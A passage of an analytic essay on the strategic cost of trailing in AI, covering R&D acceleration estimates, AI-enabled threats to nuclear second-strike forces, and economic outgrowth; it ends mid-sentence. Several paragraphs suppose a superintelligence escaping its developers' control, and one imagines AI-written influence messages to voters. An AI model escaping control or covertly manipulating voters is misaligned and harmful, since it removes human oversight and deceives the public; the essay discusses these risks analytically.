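A constant lag in months becomes a larger gap in capability when progress speeds up, and some evidence suggests it is speeding up. The evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026, interviewing staff and reviewing internal data. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR was very uncertain, and would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. On a benchmark index, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

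The increase was only 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. That might mean Anthropic is pulling away from the rest, but METR gives two other explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

In Epoch AI's figures, a gap of 8 points and a lag of four months suggest that the best models were improving by about 2 points a month. To see how faster progress would affect a follower, suppose the leader's pace doubles every year from there.

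| Year | Leader's pace (points a month) | Gap if the follower stays four months behind | Lag that would keep the gap at 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 points | 4 months |
| 2 | 4 | 16 points | 2 months |
| 3 | 8 | 32 points | 1 month |
| 4 | 16 | 64 points | 2 weeks |

In this example the follower stays four months behind the leader, but by the fourth year the gap in points is eight times as large. To stay that close, the follower must also double its pace every year, and it might lack the AI systems or chips that made the leader faster. If it kept improving by 2 points a month while the leader improved by 4, after one year it would be 32 points, or eight months, behind.

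With the tenfold speed-up that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, a three-month lag would equal 30 months of progress at the old pace. It would be as if a country in December 2026 had nothing better than the models of June 2024.

Anthropic is still far from a tenfold speed-up. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the company's acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, AI is adding roughly 0.8 times the old rate of progress. A tenfold speed-up would require adding nine times the old rate, about eleven times as much as AI adds now. METR's evidence is also hard for outsiders to check. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because the information could accelerate other developers. If Anthropic is right about that, it has useful knowledge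 that its followers lack.

A higher score on an index does not translate directly into more security, though. If AI is a threshold good, as warheads largely were, a follower may be safe even as the leader pulls further ahead. Bogaart and colleagues report that in a controlled test, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 attacked six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It used security fixes that had not yet reached users to work out how to exploit the flaws they repaired. By Barry's measure, the model was six or seven months behind, but it could still carry out an attack that would be dangerous to a more advanced country. The test does not show that it could defend its own country against the leader's best model.

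### Could the leader use its lead in time?

Even a large lead in AI research would be fatal to the follower only if the leader could turn it into a military advantage before the follower caught up or interfered. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that this could be slow, drawing on Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe's work on earlier general-purpose technologies. Military strength depends largely on having many of the most important weapons, and robotics has advanced more slowly than software. If the leader's AI designed a much better drone, the leader would still have to test it, build factories and produce it in large numbers. A follower a few months behind might have its own design before the leader's first production line was running.

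Software is an exception, because the leader could copy a new cyberweapon almost at once. This makes a sudden attack on a follower's infrastructure easier to imagine than a sudden conquest. The attack would give the leader a strategic monopoly only if it also reached the systems the follower needs for nuclear retaliation.

The time the follower has to respond therefore depends on what kind of power the leader needs. If the leader needs new submarine sensors, interceptors and satellites, building them could take several years after the discovery, and the follower would probably notice. An intelligence explosion might shorten that time by improving factories and robots too, but the dominance argument then requires industry to accelerate as well as research.

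### Would first place be safe?

Katzke and Futerman wrote mainly to answer Americans who use the dominance argument to justify a race. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They argue that the same assumptions make the race dangerous even for the likely winner.

If the follower believes it is about to lose its independence, it has a reason to attack the leader's project before the project succeeds. Secrecy would not solve this problem, because a follower that cannot keep up by stealing the leader's work may see an attack as its only remaining option. If the follower can steal the work and keep up, the leader gains little by racing.

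A leading state that avoided war would still have to control its AI. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the state that owned it. To give a decisive advantage, it would have to improve so quickly that no other AI or coalition of states could match it. That would leave very little time to develop methods of control, and methods that worked on one version might fail on the next. If AI could give a decisive advantage, losing control of it would therefore be both more likely and more harmful.

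The third danger is that whoever controls the AI in the winning country could use it to seize power there. The company, project leader or security officials in charge would have much the same advantage over their fellow citizens as their country had over its rivals, so a coup would be far more likely to succeed. Katzke and Futerman think that even a successful American project would probably undermine the democracy it was meant to defend.

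They give an example in which a government might still choose to build superintelligence. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it will lose control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it holds back. If it regards the two outcomes as equally bad, it will go ahead. If inspections could bring the chance of China building one below 10 per cent, holding back would become the safer choice. But a government that put its own risk of losing control at 1 per cent would want the chance of Chinese cheating to be below 1 per cent too. The case for holding back therefore depends on governments taking the risk of losing control seriously.

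Katzke and Futerman call this situation a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and only 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Neither wants to race if the other holds back, because 10 is better than 2, but each will race if it expects the other to. This differs from the usual picture of an arms race, in which each side prefers to race whatever the other does.

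Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question the dominance argument because a state has a decisive strategic advantage only while it controls the AI that provides it. An intelligence explosion is the most likely way to open a huge lead, but also the most likely way to lose control, so the scenario in which the follower is furthest behind may leave no one with the advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues think a full-speed intelligence explosion with existing safeguards would lead to loss of control by default.

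This is a good reason for the leader not to race, but it offers a follower little protection. An AI that escaped the leader's control could harm the follower too. The follower therefore has an interest in how carefully the leader develops AI, and may be safer behind a careful leader than level with a reckless rival.

### Would the leader use its advantage?

The country that leads in AI might have the power to destroy or subjugate a rival and decide not to. Some advocates of an American lead make such dominance sound fairly benign. Katzke and Futerman note that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which the United States would permanently hold the position it had when the Soviet Union collapsed. A Russian or Chinese official may remember 1991 as the breakup of a great power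 rather than as the victory for freedom that many Americans remember.

The follower also has to consider the leading state's future governments. If the advantage lasted for decades, one aggressive government might be enough to end the follower's independence. This is the commitment problem again, since no government can bind its successors. The follower would be unwise to rely on the leading state's good intentions, but conquest would not be certain. The leading state might want trade, influence or security from attack, and might be able to get them without destroying anyone.

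### The American atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic weapons for four years, far longer than any of the lags that Raschka measured. During those years, the Soviet Union still tightened its control of eastern Europe, backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. The United States never gained lasting dominance, and its monopoly ended in a nuclear standoff with the Soviet Union.

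Several premises of the dominance argument failed in this case. The Soviet Union caught up partly by copying American designs that spies in the Manhattan Project had passed to it. The United States also had trouble turning its lead into usable power. In mid-1948 it had only about 50 bombs, and the Soviet army was itself a deterrent. American leaders had moral objections to starting a preventive war, though nobody knows how long these would have lasted if they had expected to win with few losses.

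The nuclear comparison is less reassuring about an intelligence explosion, because having an atomic bomb did not help American scientists design the next one ten times faster. If AI did speed up research that much, a leader could make four years of technical progress in five months. Whether falling behind was fatal would then depend on how much of that progress the leader could turn into weapons before the follower responded.

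But the United States in 1945 faced a rival with no nuclear weapons, whereas China, the country most likely to be second in AI, already has hundreds of warheads. An AI leader that wanted to dominate China would first need a way to escape nuclear retaliation.

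## Would a small nuclear arsenal still protect a state that is behind in AI?

To escape retaliation, a leader could destroy the follower's weapons before launch, stop the launch order from reaching them, or intercept the missiles in flight. It could also combine these methods, as the attacker did in the 200-warhead example. A small arsenal protects the follower as long as the leader cannot count on the combination working.

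### Fearon's argument

James Fearon doubts that AI could make a leader confident of disarming a nuclear rival. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that a disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at nearly the same time. It would involve thousands of uncertain steps, which the leader could never rehearse against the real target. AI might produce better simulations, but nobody could check them before the war.

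Suppose a strike has 1,000 essential steps, each with an independent 99.9 per cent chance of success. The chance that they all succeed is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. For the whole strike to have a 99 per cent chance of success, each step could fail only about once in 100,000 attempts. A real attacker would have spares, such as a second warhead for each silo, so most single failures would not ruin the plan. But spares would not help if the list of targets was wrong.

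The follower could also make the strike harder. It could build decoys, disconnect its launch systems from outside networks, and choose hiding places by private coin tosses, which no AI could predict. If missile defences became nearly perfect, it could deliver bombs by underwater drone or smuggle them into the leader's cities in advance. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences could not stop. Most of these measures do not require AI as good as the leader's, but some are dangerous. A government that found a foreign bomb in one of its ports might treat the discovery as the start of a war.

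Fearon uses North Korea to show how small a nuclear arsenal can deter a much stronger state. North Korea has 7 per cent as many people as the United States, a tiny economy and thousands fewer warheads, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. The United States has also been unable to make it give them up. Fearon concludes that even enormous economic growth from AI would not let the leading state conquer such a country.

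North Korea is good evidence that a small nuclear arsenal can deter a richer state with a larger one. It is weaker evidence that a small arsenal would deter an AI leader that could find and intercept weapons much better than anyone can today. North Korea also has artillery that protected it before it had nuclear weapons and still threatens Seoul.

Fearon has no answer to some imagined threats, such as an AI that could brainwash a country's generals. He objects that we cannot plan sensibly if we assume AI could have any power that physics permits. That is reasonable advice for governments, but it does not protect a state that is behind if AI turns out to have one of those powers.

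### Could AI find the weapons?

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, explained why on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026. An attacker may have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Radar works poorly under water, so navies depend mainly on sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other.

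AI could help the leader find missile submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar, which might detect their wakes. It could also direct underwater drones. But most drones have limited endurance, and the leader would need enormous numbers of them, some in waters that the follower defends. The follower could also jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

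Mobile launchers look more vulnerable. The United States probably already collects more data than its analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers in public, which provides images for training AI to recognize them. AI could help even without finding each launcher's exact position. In unclassified studies, an attacker usually bombards the whole area where a launcher might be, so narrowing that area reduces the number of warheads needed. If the area is 10,000 square kilometres and one warhead can destroy a launcher anywhere within 50 square kilometres, the attacker needs 200 warheads for each launcher. If AI narrows the area to 100 square kilometres, the attacker needs only two.

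The countermeasures are cheap. The follower could hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers or drive the real ones faster. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* adds that AI would also help the side that is hiding. It could insert false images into satellite feeds or steer underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine.

Edward Geist, an analyst at RAND, argues that even a very powerful computer could do only so much with all this data. Lin (2025), reviewing Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, gives two reasons. The data may be wrong, because sensors fail and enemies plant false information. The leader needs a theory of the enemy's deception to decide which data to ignore, and more data that is just as doubtful may not show whether the theory is right. The calculation may also be too large. If each of 100 sensor contacts could be either a launcher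 or a decoy, there are 2^100 possible combinations. A computer that checked a billion billion combinations every second would need about 40,000 years to check them all.

But a good algorithm would not check every combination. Lin points out that Geist's result applies to the worst case, and ordinary cases may be much easier. An approximate answer may also be good enough, since an attacker that can bombard an area does not need an exact location, and one with missile defences does not need to find every launcher. The attacker might therefore still get a useful picture of the follower's forces, though the limits of computing make a perfect one unlikely. Unreliable data seems a more serious problem for the attacker, because the follower knows its own forces and can test its tricks on them.

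### Could the leader stop the order or the missiles?

The leader might instead use cyberattacks to stop the follower from ordering retaliation. Winter-Levy considers this the most plausible way for AI to affect command systems, but also the hardest to assess. The United States has more than 150 separate systems for nuclear command, and some countries have bunkers up to 700 metres underground. An attacker would need to stay undetected inside the follower's networks, and could not test its software on them because the test might look like the start of a war.

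Even a successful attack might only delay retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the government has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union had a backup system for sending launch orders in the same situation. North Korea announced in 2022 that an attack on its command system would trigger an automatic nuclear strike. A delay could still be very useful to the state ahead in AI if it needed a few more hours to find the remaining launchers.

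Missile defence has to stop weapons travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, often surrounded by decoys. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* gives each of the 44 American interceptors a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If each interceptor's success were independent, firing four at each of 11 incoming missiles would give the United States about a 63 per cent chance of stopping them all. But a decoy that fooled one interceptor would probably fool the other three. Winter-Levy says the United States may spend around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's.

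### What if the leader moves faster?

Many of the follower's options take time. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), construction of the first American Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031. A follower that learned today that its submarines were visible could hang netting over roads within weeks, but at the Columbia's pace it could not have a new kind of submarine until the late 2030s.

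The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a nuclear arsenal only gives a state time, and that a state without its own AI industry cannot use that time well. It compares a state that is behind in AI with the Soviet Union of the mid-1950s, which relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. If the United States had suddenly acquired a complete force of intercontinental missiles then, it would have been tempted to strike. In reality, missiles arrived slowly enough for the Soviet Union to respond. AI could leave too little time to respond if it compressed years of military research into months.

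Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that this could change their conclusion. They see a race between the leader turning AI into a military advantage and the follower adapting. The leader could move fastest by using AI to get more out of data it already collects. It would not have to build anything new, and the follower might not notice. The leader already has missiles to aim at any targets it finds, so this could plausibly happen within months. Building new satellites and interceptors would take longer.

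In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) makes the most detailed case that a state leading in AI could destroy a rival's small arsenal. He argues that a disarming strike has been too expensive rather than impossible. By the mid-2030s, AI could do much of the engineering and paperwork behind military equipment, which would cut the equipment's cost by a factor of ten. The leading state could then afford large fleets of radar satellites, underwater drones and space-based interceptors. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might reduce a strike's death toll from millions to tens of thousands and make the state's leaders less reluctant to order one.

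His figures do not fully support the tenfold saving. At the two rocket-launch companies he examines, production accounts for 31 to 51 per cent of spending. If AI made all their research and administration free, their costs would fall by a factor of only two to three. A tenfold saving would also require much cheaper production and components. He expects both, because skilled office work is part of their cost too.

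The size of the saving matters because an interceptor has usually cost more than the missile it stops. In one of Pimpale's examples, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor $10 million. Making the interceptor ten times cheaper would make the costs equal. That would not be enough to defeat a rival of similar wealth, but the United States could outspend North Korea or Britain many times over.

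Pimpale estimates that, after gaining a large enough lead in AI, the leader would need two to five years to overcome a small nuclear arsenal. A simple calculation shows why doing this in months might be difficult. Suppose a new detection network takes four years to design and two to build. If AI makes design ten times faster but does not affect construction, the total falls from six years to 2.4. To finish in six months, the leader would have to speed up its factories and launch sites too.

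China could add launchers and decoys in two to five years, especially with a domestic AI industry to help. Smaller nuclear powers would have more trouble. Pimpale notes that in peacetime most nuclear weapons are at known bases, and only a few submarines are hidden. Britain may have just one submarine at sea, and neither Britain nor France has mobile launchers. An attacker that could hit Britain's bases without warning would then have to find only one submarine, instead of facing Fearon's problem of destroying many hidden weapons at once. Britain could respond by keeping two submarines at sea, but it has only four.

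Small arsenals are also easier to intercept. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that reliably stopping one North Korean Hwasong-18 soon after launch would take more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit, because most would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. Pimpale thinks a leader with advanced AI could afford about 100,000 interceptors. On these figures, that many could stop about 60 such missiles launched together from one area. That might be enough against North Korea, but China has about 320 silos for intercontinental missiles, as well as mobile launchers and submarines.

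### The 200-warhead example with better attackers

In the original example, an attacker destroyed 95 per cent of 200 warheads and missile defences stopped half of the rest, so five got through. Now suppose that AI raises these figures to 99.5 per cent and 90 per cent. The expected number of arrivals is

200 × 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.1

For a state with 6,000 warheads, it is

6,000 × 0.005 × 0.1 = 3

The table compares several levels of attack. It assumes that each warhead's fate is independent of the others.

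| Destroyed before launch | Survivors intercepted | Expected arrivals from 200 | Chance of at least one | Expected arrivals from 6,000 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 5 | 99% | 150 | Nearly 100% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.2 | 18% | 6 | Over 99% |
| 99.5% | 90% | 0.1 | 10% | 3 | 95% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.06 | 6% |

In the first row, both states can retaliate, so Brodie was right that the extra warheads add little. In the second and third rows, the larger arsenal still deters, but the smaller one probably does not. The claim that a small arsenal is sufficient therefore fails once the attacker is good enough at preventing retaliation, because the number of warheads needed to be sure of retaliating rises from a few hundred to several thousand. In the last row, even 6,000 warheads may not be enough.

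The table probably overstates how well an attacker would do against the larger arsenal. To destroy the same percentage of 6,000 warheads, the attacker would have to find and hit far more targets. If it destroyed 99.5 per cent, 30 warheads would survive, compared with one from the smaller arsenal, and the same number of interceptors would stop a smaller share of them.

The independence assumption matters even more. Suppose a single flaw in the follower's command system lets the leader block every launch 98 per cent of the time, and in the other 2 per cent five of the 200 warheads get through. On average, 0.1 warheads still get through, but the chance of any retaliation falls from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. A state with 6,000 warheads and the same flaw would do no better, since all its warheads would fail together. A follower would gain more from a second, separate way of ordering a launch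 than from thousands of extra warheads.

Shared mistakes can also hurt the attacker. Suppose the leader calculates that it can destroy 99.5 per cent of the warheads and intercept 90 per cent of the rest, but there is a 10 per cent chance that its intelligence is badly wrong and the original figures of 95 and 50 per cent apply. The chance that at least one of 200 warheads arrives rises from about 10 per cent to 18 per cent, and the expected number of arrivals rises from 0.1 to about 0.6. Fearon's point about testing is strongest here, because a leader that cannot rehearse the strike cannot easily rule out such a mistake, however good its AI is.

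### Impossible, doubtful or only feared to be doubtful

If AI made retaliation impossible, and the leading state knew it, a small nuclear power would be no safer than a country without nuclear weapons. It would depend on its army, its geography, its allies and the leading state's restraint. States without arsenals might also lose the protection of a nuclear ally. If China could disarm the United States, the American guarantee to Japan would no longer deter China from attacking Japan. If the United States could disarm everyone else, its allies might be safe from other countries but would have no protector if they fell out with Washington.

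AI is more likely to make retaliation doubtful. How much this would harm the follower depends on how the leader sees the risk. By Gallois's reasoning, if the prize is worth two cities, an expected loss of 0.1 cities will not deter an attack, but an expected loss of three will. In the third row of the table, 200 warheads would therefore no longer protect the follower, but 6,000 still would. Bundy would have expected a one-in-ten chance of losing a city to deter any sane political leader. Lalwani doubts that a president would strike even if an AI system reported with complete certainty where all of China's weapons were, because the president would still wonder whether the system was right.

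Doubt about whether a first strike would destroy every weapon has deterred attackers before, but under better conditions. In the mid-1970s, an attacker would very probably have missed at least one of China's mobile missiles. In the third row, the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of facing no retaliation from an arsenal of 200 warheads. A small nuclear power in that position might still deter an unprovoked attack, but it would be less safe in a serious crisis, when the state leading in AI might fear being attacked itself.

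States without nuclear weapons would also be worse off if retaliation became doubtful. A protector with a less reliable arsenal would have more reason to stay out of a war over someone else's territory, and the state leading in AI would know this. NATO members that rely on Britain or France to supplement American protection would be less protected.

Mistaken beliefs about whether the follower's weapons are secure could also be dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the mere impression that an adversary can locate a state's nuclear forces could undermine deterrence. If the leader wrongly believes that it can disarm the follower, it may attack and suffer retaliation. If the follower wrongly believes that it is vulnerable, it may take dangerous precautions, even though the leader is still deterred. Chinese leaders were in a milder version of this position for about ten years before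 they trusted their own missiles.

China could wait until its forces improved, but a follower that feared a sudden breakthrough in AI might not feel able to. It could plan to launch as soon as its sensors indicated an attack, or let local commanders fire without orders from the capital. Either policy would make a disarming strike harder, but would also make a false alarm or mistake more likely to start a nuclear war. Smaller powers would have the most reason to take these risks, because they can lose fewer weapons before they are unable to retaliate.

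Fear could also make the leader more cautious. The Modern War Institute notes that if both sides expect deception, neither can be confident of a successful first strike. A small nuclear power might therefore gain from keeping the leader unsure about its forces, as China did.

A state with no arsenal has no such secret to keep. If it stopped trusting its protector, it might try to build its own bomb. It would then have to get through the years before it could retaliate, while a leader with better intelligence than Kennedy's looked for its nuclear plants.

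## If nuclear deterrence holds, what would second place in AI cost?

A follower whose nuclear arsenal still worked could expect to keep its territory. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that whether nuclear arsenals still work matters more than who builds AGI. If AGI let the leader disable every other country's nuclear arsenal, the leader could demand tribute or annex large parts of the world. If it did not, the leader would be very rich and very strong in conventional war, but would not "rule the world".

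The follower would mainly lose influence abroad. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten American survival and nobody would have believed a nuclear threat. Nuclear powers usually keep such conflicts conventional, and the side with better conventional forces can expect to win. Goldstein and Salib think a leader with AGI might therefore fight proxy wars almost at will, backing one side in another country while a rival backs the other. That could mean many more wars without much more risk of a nuclear one, provided the leader did not attack countries with working arsenals. If the United States were the follower, it could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but it could hardly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

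Only a superpower has that much influence to lose. Countries without nuclear weapons would probably suffer most, since the proxy wars would take place on their land. The leader in AI might still lose some of these wars. Winter-Levy pointed out on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the United States had far better technology than its enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan but lost both wars.

Winter-Levy's main example of what a follower can keep is Russia. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and American conventional forces are much stronger, but Washington has limited leverage over Moscow on issues Russian leaders care about enough. Winter-Levy argues that disputes between nuclear powers depend less on strength than on which side cares more and will run the greater risk. A government defending its territory or its own survival usually cares more than the one putting pressure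 on it. Fearon gives the more extreme example of North Korea, which resists pressure from the United States and South Korea even though together they have about 1,000 times its economic output.

Russia has more usable warheads than any other country, so North Korea is the better evidence about small arsenals. It is also a warning, because it has kept its independence while most of its people have stayed poor.

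### Outgrowing a rival without fighting

The country that leads in AI might not need to coerce anyone. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether such a country could come to produce nearly all of the world's output without attacking other countries or breaking international norms. He calls the analysis speculative.

If two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative size never changes. Davidson thinks AGI could end this pattern. A country could spend its output on more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output, which would pay for more AI systems and robots. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger. (He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth much.) In his simplest model, with no trade and no copying, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output, which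 gives

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is the country's output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k is a constant that sets how much size speeds up growth. Suppose the leader starts with an output of 60, the follower starts with 40, and k is 0.001. The leader then begins by growing at 6 per cent a year and the follower at 4 per cent. The table compares this model with one in which those two rates never change.

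| Year | Leader, steady growth | Follower, steady growth | Leader's share | Leader, accelerating growth | Follower, accelerating growth | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 80 | 49 | 62% | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 10 | 107 | 59 | 64% | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 144 | 72 | 67% | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 152 | 75 | 67% | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 16.5 | 157 | 76 | 67% | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

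The two models would be hard to tell apart by their shares for the first ten years. The accelerating model must fail eventually, because it gives the leader infinite output before the end of year 17. Davidson's argument requires only that the economy eventually doubles every couple of years or faster.

In this example, the follower's output nearly triples, and its citizens might be quite content. But by year 16 the leader's economy is about 13.5 times as large as the follower's, close to the ratio between the US and Russian economies, and six months later it is 51 times as large. A leader that rich could pay for better conventional forces, more proxies and, as Pimpale warned, more ways to find and intercept the follower's warheads. The leader's growth could therefore weaken the deterrent that had protected the follower.

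Trade among other countries makes it harder for a leader to outgrow the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if everyone else traded with one another, their larger bloc would grow faster. A leader needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the United States could get there, since Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar increase would give the United States about 70 per cent. (This works if the eightfold increase applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would rise from 1:3 to 8:3 and make the American share 73 per cent.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

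No country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover the knowledge of ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips. Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade that temporarily cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. He thinks the leading country might accept even that if its economy were doubling every year or faster, because it would soon recover.

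He takes copying more seriously. A follower can adopt technologies without paying to discover them, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. American AI companies would also want to sell abroad, because AI is most valuable when combined with factories, materials and workers, most of which are in other countries. In one of Davidson's examples, American AI shows workers in Germany how to build better robots in German factories. Those robots are then in Germany, where they can build the next generation. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that made Americans richer.

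Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends existing controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A commenter on the forum version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, thought secrecy would be easier than Davidson suggests, because once AI systems did all the research, no human would know the important secrets or be able to leak them. That is plausible for research, but customers abroad could still learn how a robot works by taking it apart.

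Britain and France might fall behind even as members of an American-led bloc, because if 51 of 100 equal economies can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might hold a bloc together. The leader could also make a temporary advantage permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could claim more than 60 per cent of the sun's energy.

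### Pressure too small for a nuclear reply

A leader could also hold the follower back through steps that are each too small to justify a nuclear reply but together do a great deal of harm. Suppose the leader took 20 measures over several years, each lowering the follower's output by 2 per cent. No sane government would start a nuclear war over any one of them, but together they would reduce the follower's output to about 67 per cent (0.98 to the power of 20) of what it would otherwise have been.

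Cyberattacks suit this approach because the leader can adjust the damage and deny responsibility. But a cyberweapon that wrecked a country's power grid, like the one Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, might kill so many people that the victim would treat it as an act of war. In 2018 the US government said it might consider using nuclear weapons after a non-nuclear strategic attack on civilian infrastructure. Influence operations are harder to deter. If the leader's AI wrote persuasive messages to millions of voters, the follower might never find out who sent them or whether they changed an election.

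Denying China chips is already American policy. In a January 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs, Colin Kahl, a former US defence official, explained that American companies can absorb the enormous computing costs of serving their customers, and that Chinese companies cannot easily do the same. The shortage of chips therefore limits both the quality of Chinese AI and how many people can use it. Access to models is even easier to cut off, since a company can close a foreign customer's account in minutes.

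Winter-Levy doubts that such measures would make a nuclear-armed state obey. He calls the record of sanctions, cyber operations and information operations against such states extremely mixed, "to put it very generously". But that record concerns attempts to change what a government does, and a state leading in AI would not need obedience if it only wanted its rival to stay behind. Sanctions have not made North Korea give up its nuclear weapons, for example, but they have helped to keep it poor.

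Some followers can push back without a nuclear threat. In October 2025, China announced much wider controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons. Within weeks, China and the United States agreed to a one-year truce in which China suspended the new controls and the United States suspended one of its own export rules. A smaller follower with nothing comparable to withhold would have had less leverage.

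### Does it matter who arrives first?

These dangers are greatest if better AI quickly makes a country richer and stronger. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks national power depends more on how widely a country uses a technology than on who invents it. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), he criticized American officials for preparing for a sprint to AGI lasting a few years. He expects a "diffusion marathon", in which countries spread AI through their economies over decades.

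Ding usually compares AI to electricity. He told the South China Morning Post in *China vs. USA* (2026) that Americans did not see productivity gains until four decades after the first electric dynamo, because other inventions, such as steam turbines, were needed first. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* adds that Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, but the balance of power did not change and every developed country now has it. Ding would judge a country less by its best laboratories than by whether small businesses in Iowa, or in the inland Chinese province of Qinghai, can use what those laboratories produce.

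The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar view by studying AI itself. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that AI's benefits and risks come when people deploy it, many steps after the initial invention. A better model changes little until companies have reorganized their work around it, and companies in a second-place country can meanwhile reorganize around a slightly older model.

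Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five races between the United States and China. The countries compete to invent better AI, to use it in their armed forces and intelligence agencies and in their economies, and to supply it to the rest of the world. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which both should want to avoid. Kahl and Mitre think the United States has a narrow lead in invention and a weaker position elsewhere. China installs more industrial robots than any other country, and some of its factories run around the clock without human workers.

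AI use is difficult to measure. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a Microsoft estimate from November 2025 that 26.3 per cent of working-age Americans and 15.4 per cent of working-age Chinese used AI. By that estimate, the United States has a clear lead per person, but China has more users, about 150 million to 58 million. Neither the rates nor the totals measure how much users gained.

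On this view, a follower can do well because knowledge of AI spreads easily. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's o1, a model released in September 2024 that used more computing power to reason before answering. OpenAI said little about how o1 worked, but its success showed competitors what to aim for, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Arbel and Tokson accept that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades. Those leads depend on factories, capital and unwritten practical knowledge, so a lead in chips may last much longer than a lead in models.

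The main objection is that AI, unlike electricity, might be able to install itself. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), some people expect highly capable AI to adapt to each organization, solve its own deployment problems and learn on the job. The decades Ding describes might then shrink to a few years. Adoption so far has been uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that coding assistants came into wide use among programmers within one to four years. But small and medium-sized businesses, which employ 60 per cent of the world's workers, often lack the expertise, computing power or money to adopt AI.

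Faster adoption does not necessarily favour the leader, since a follower with similar AI could adopt it just as quickly. It would favour the leader if the follower could not get similar AI, or if the leader's economy was already accelerating in the way Davidson describes. Ding's account seems closer to what is happening now, while people still have to deploy AI and do most physical work.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that a follower might even overtake the winner. He expects AI accidents to become common as companies and governments connect AI agents to complicated systems that already fail in unpredictable ways. The benefit left after the costs of those accidents is then what matters to a country. In his illustration, a runner-up whose costs are 5 per cent lower than the winner's starts later but eventually pulls ahead.

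How long that takes depends heavily on how much damage the accidents do. Suppose AI brings each country benefits worth 100 a year, and the runner-up gets AI five years late.

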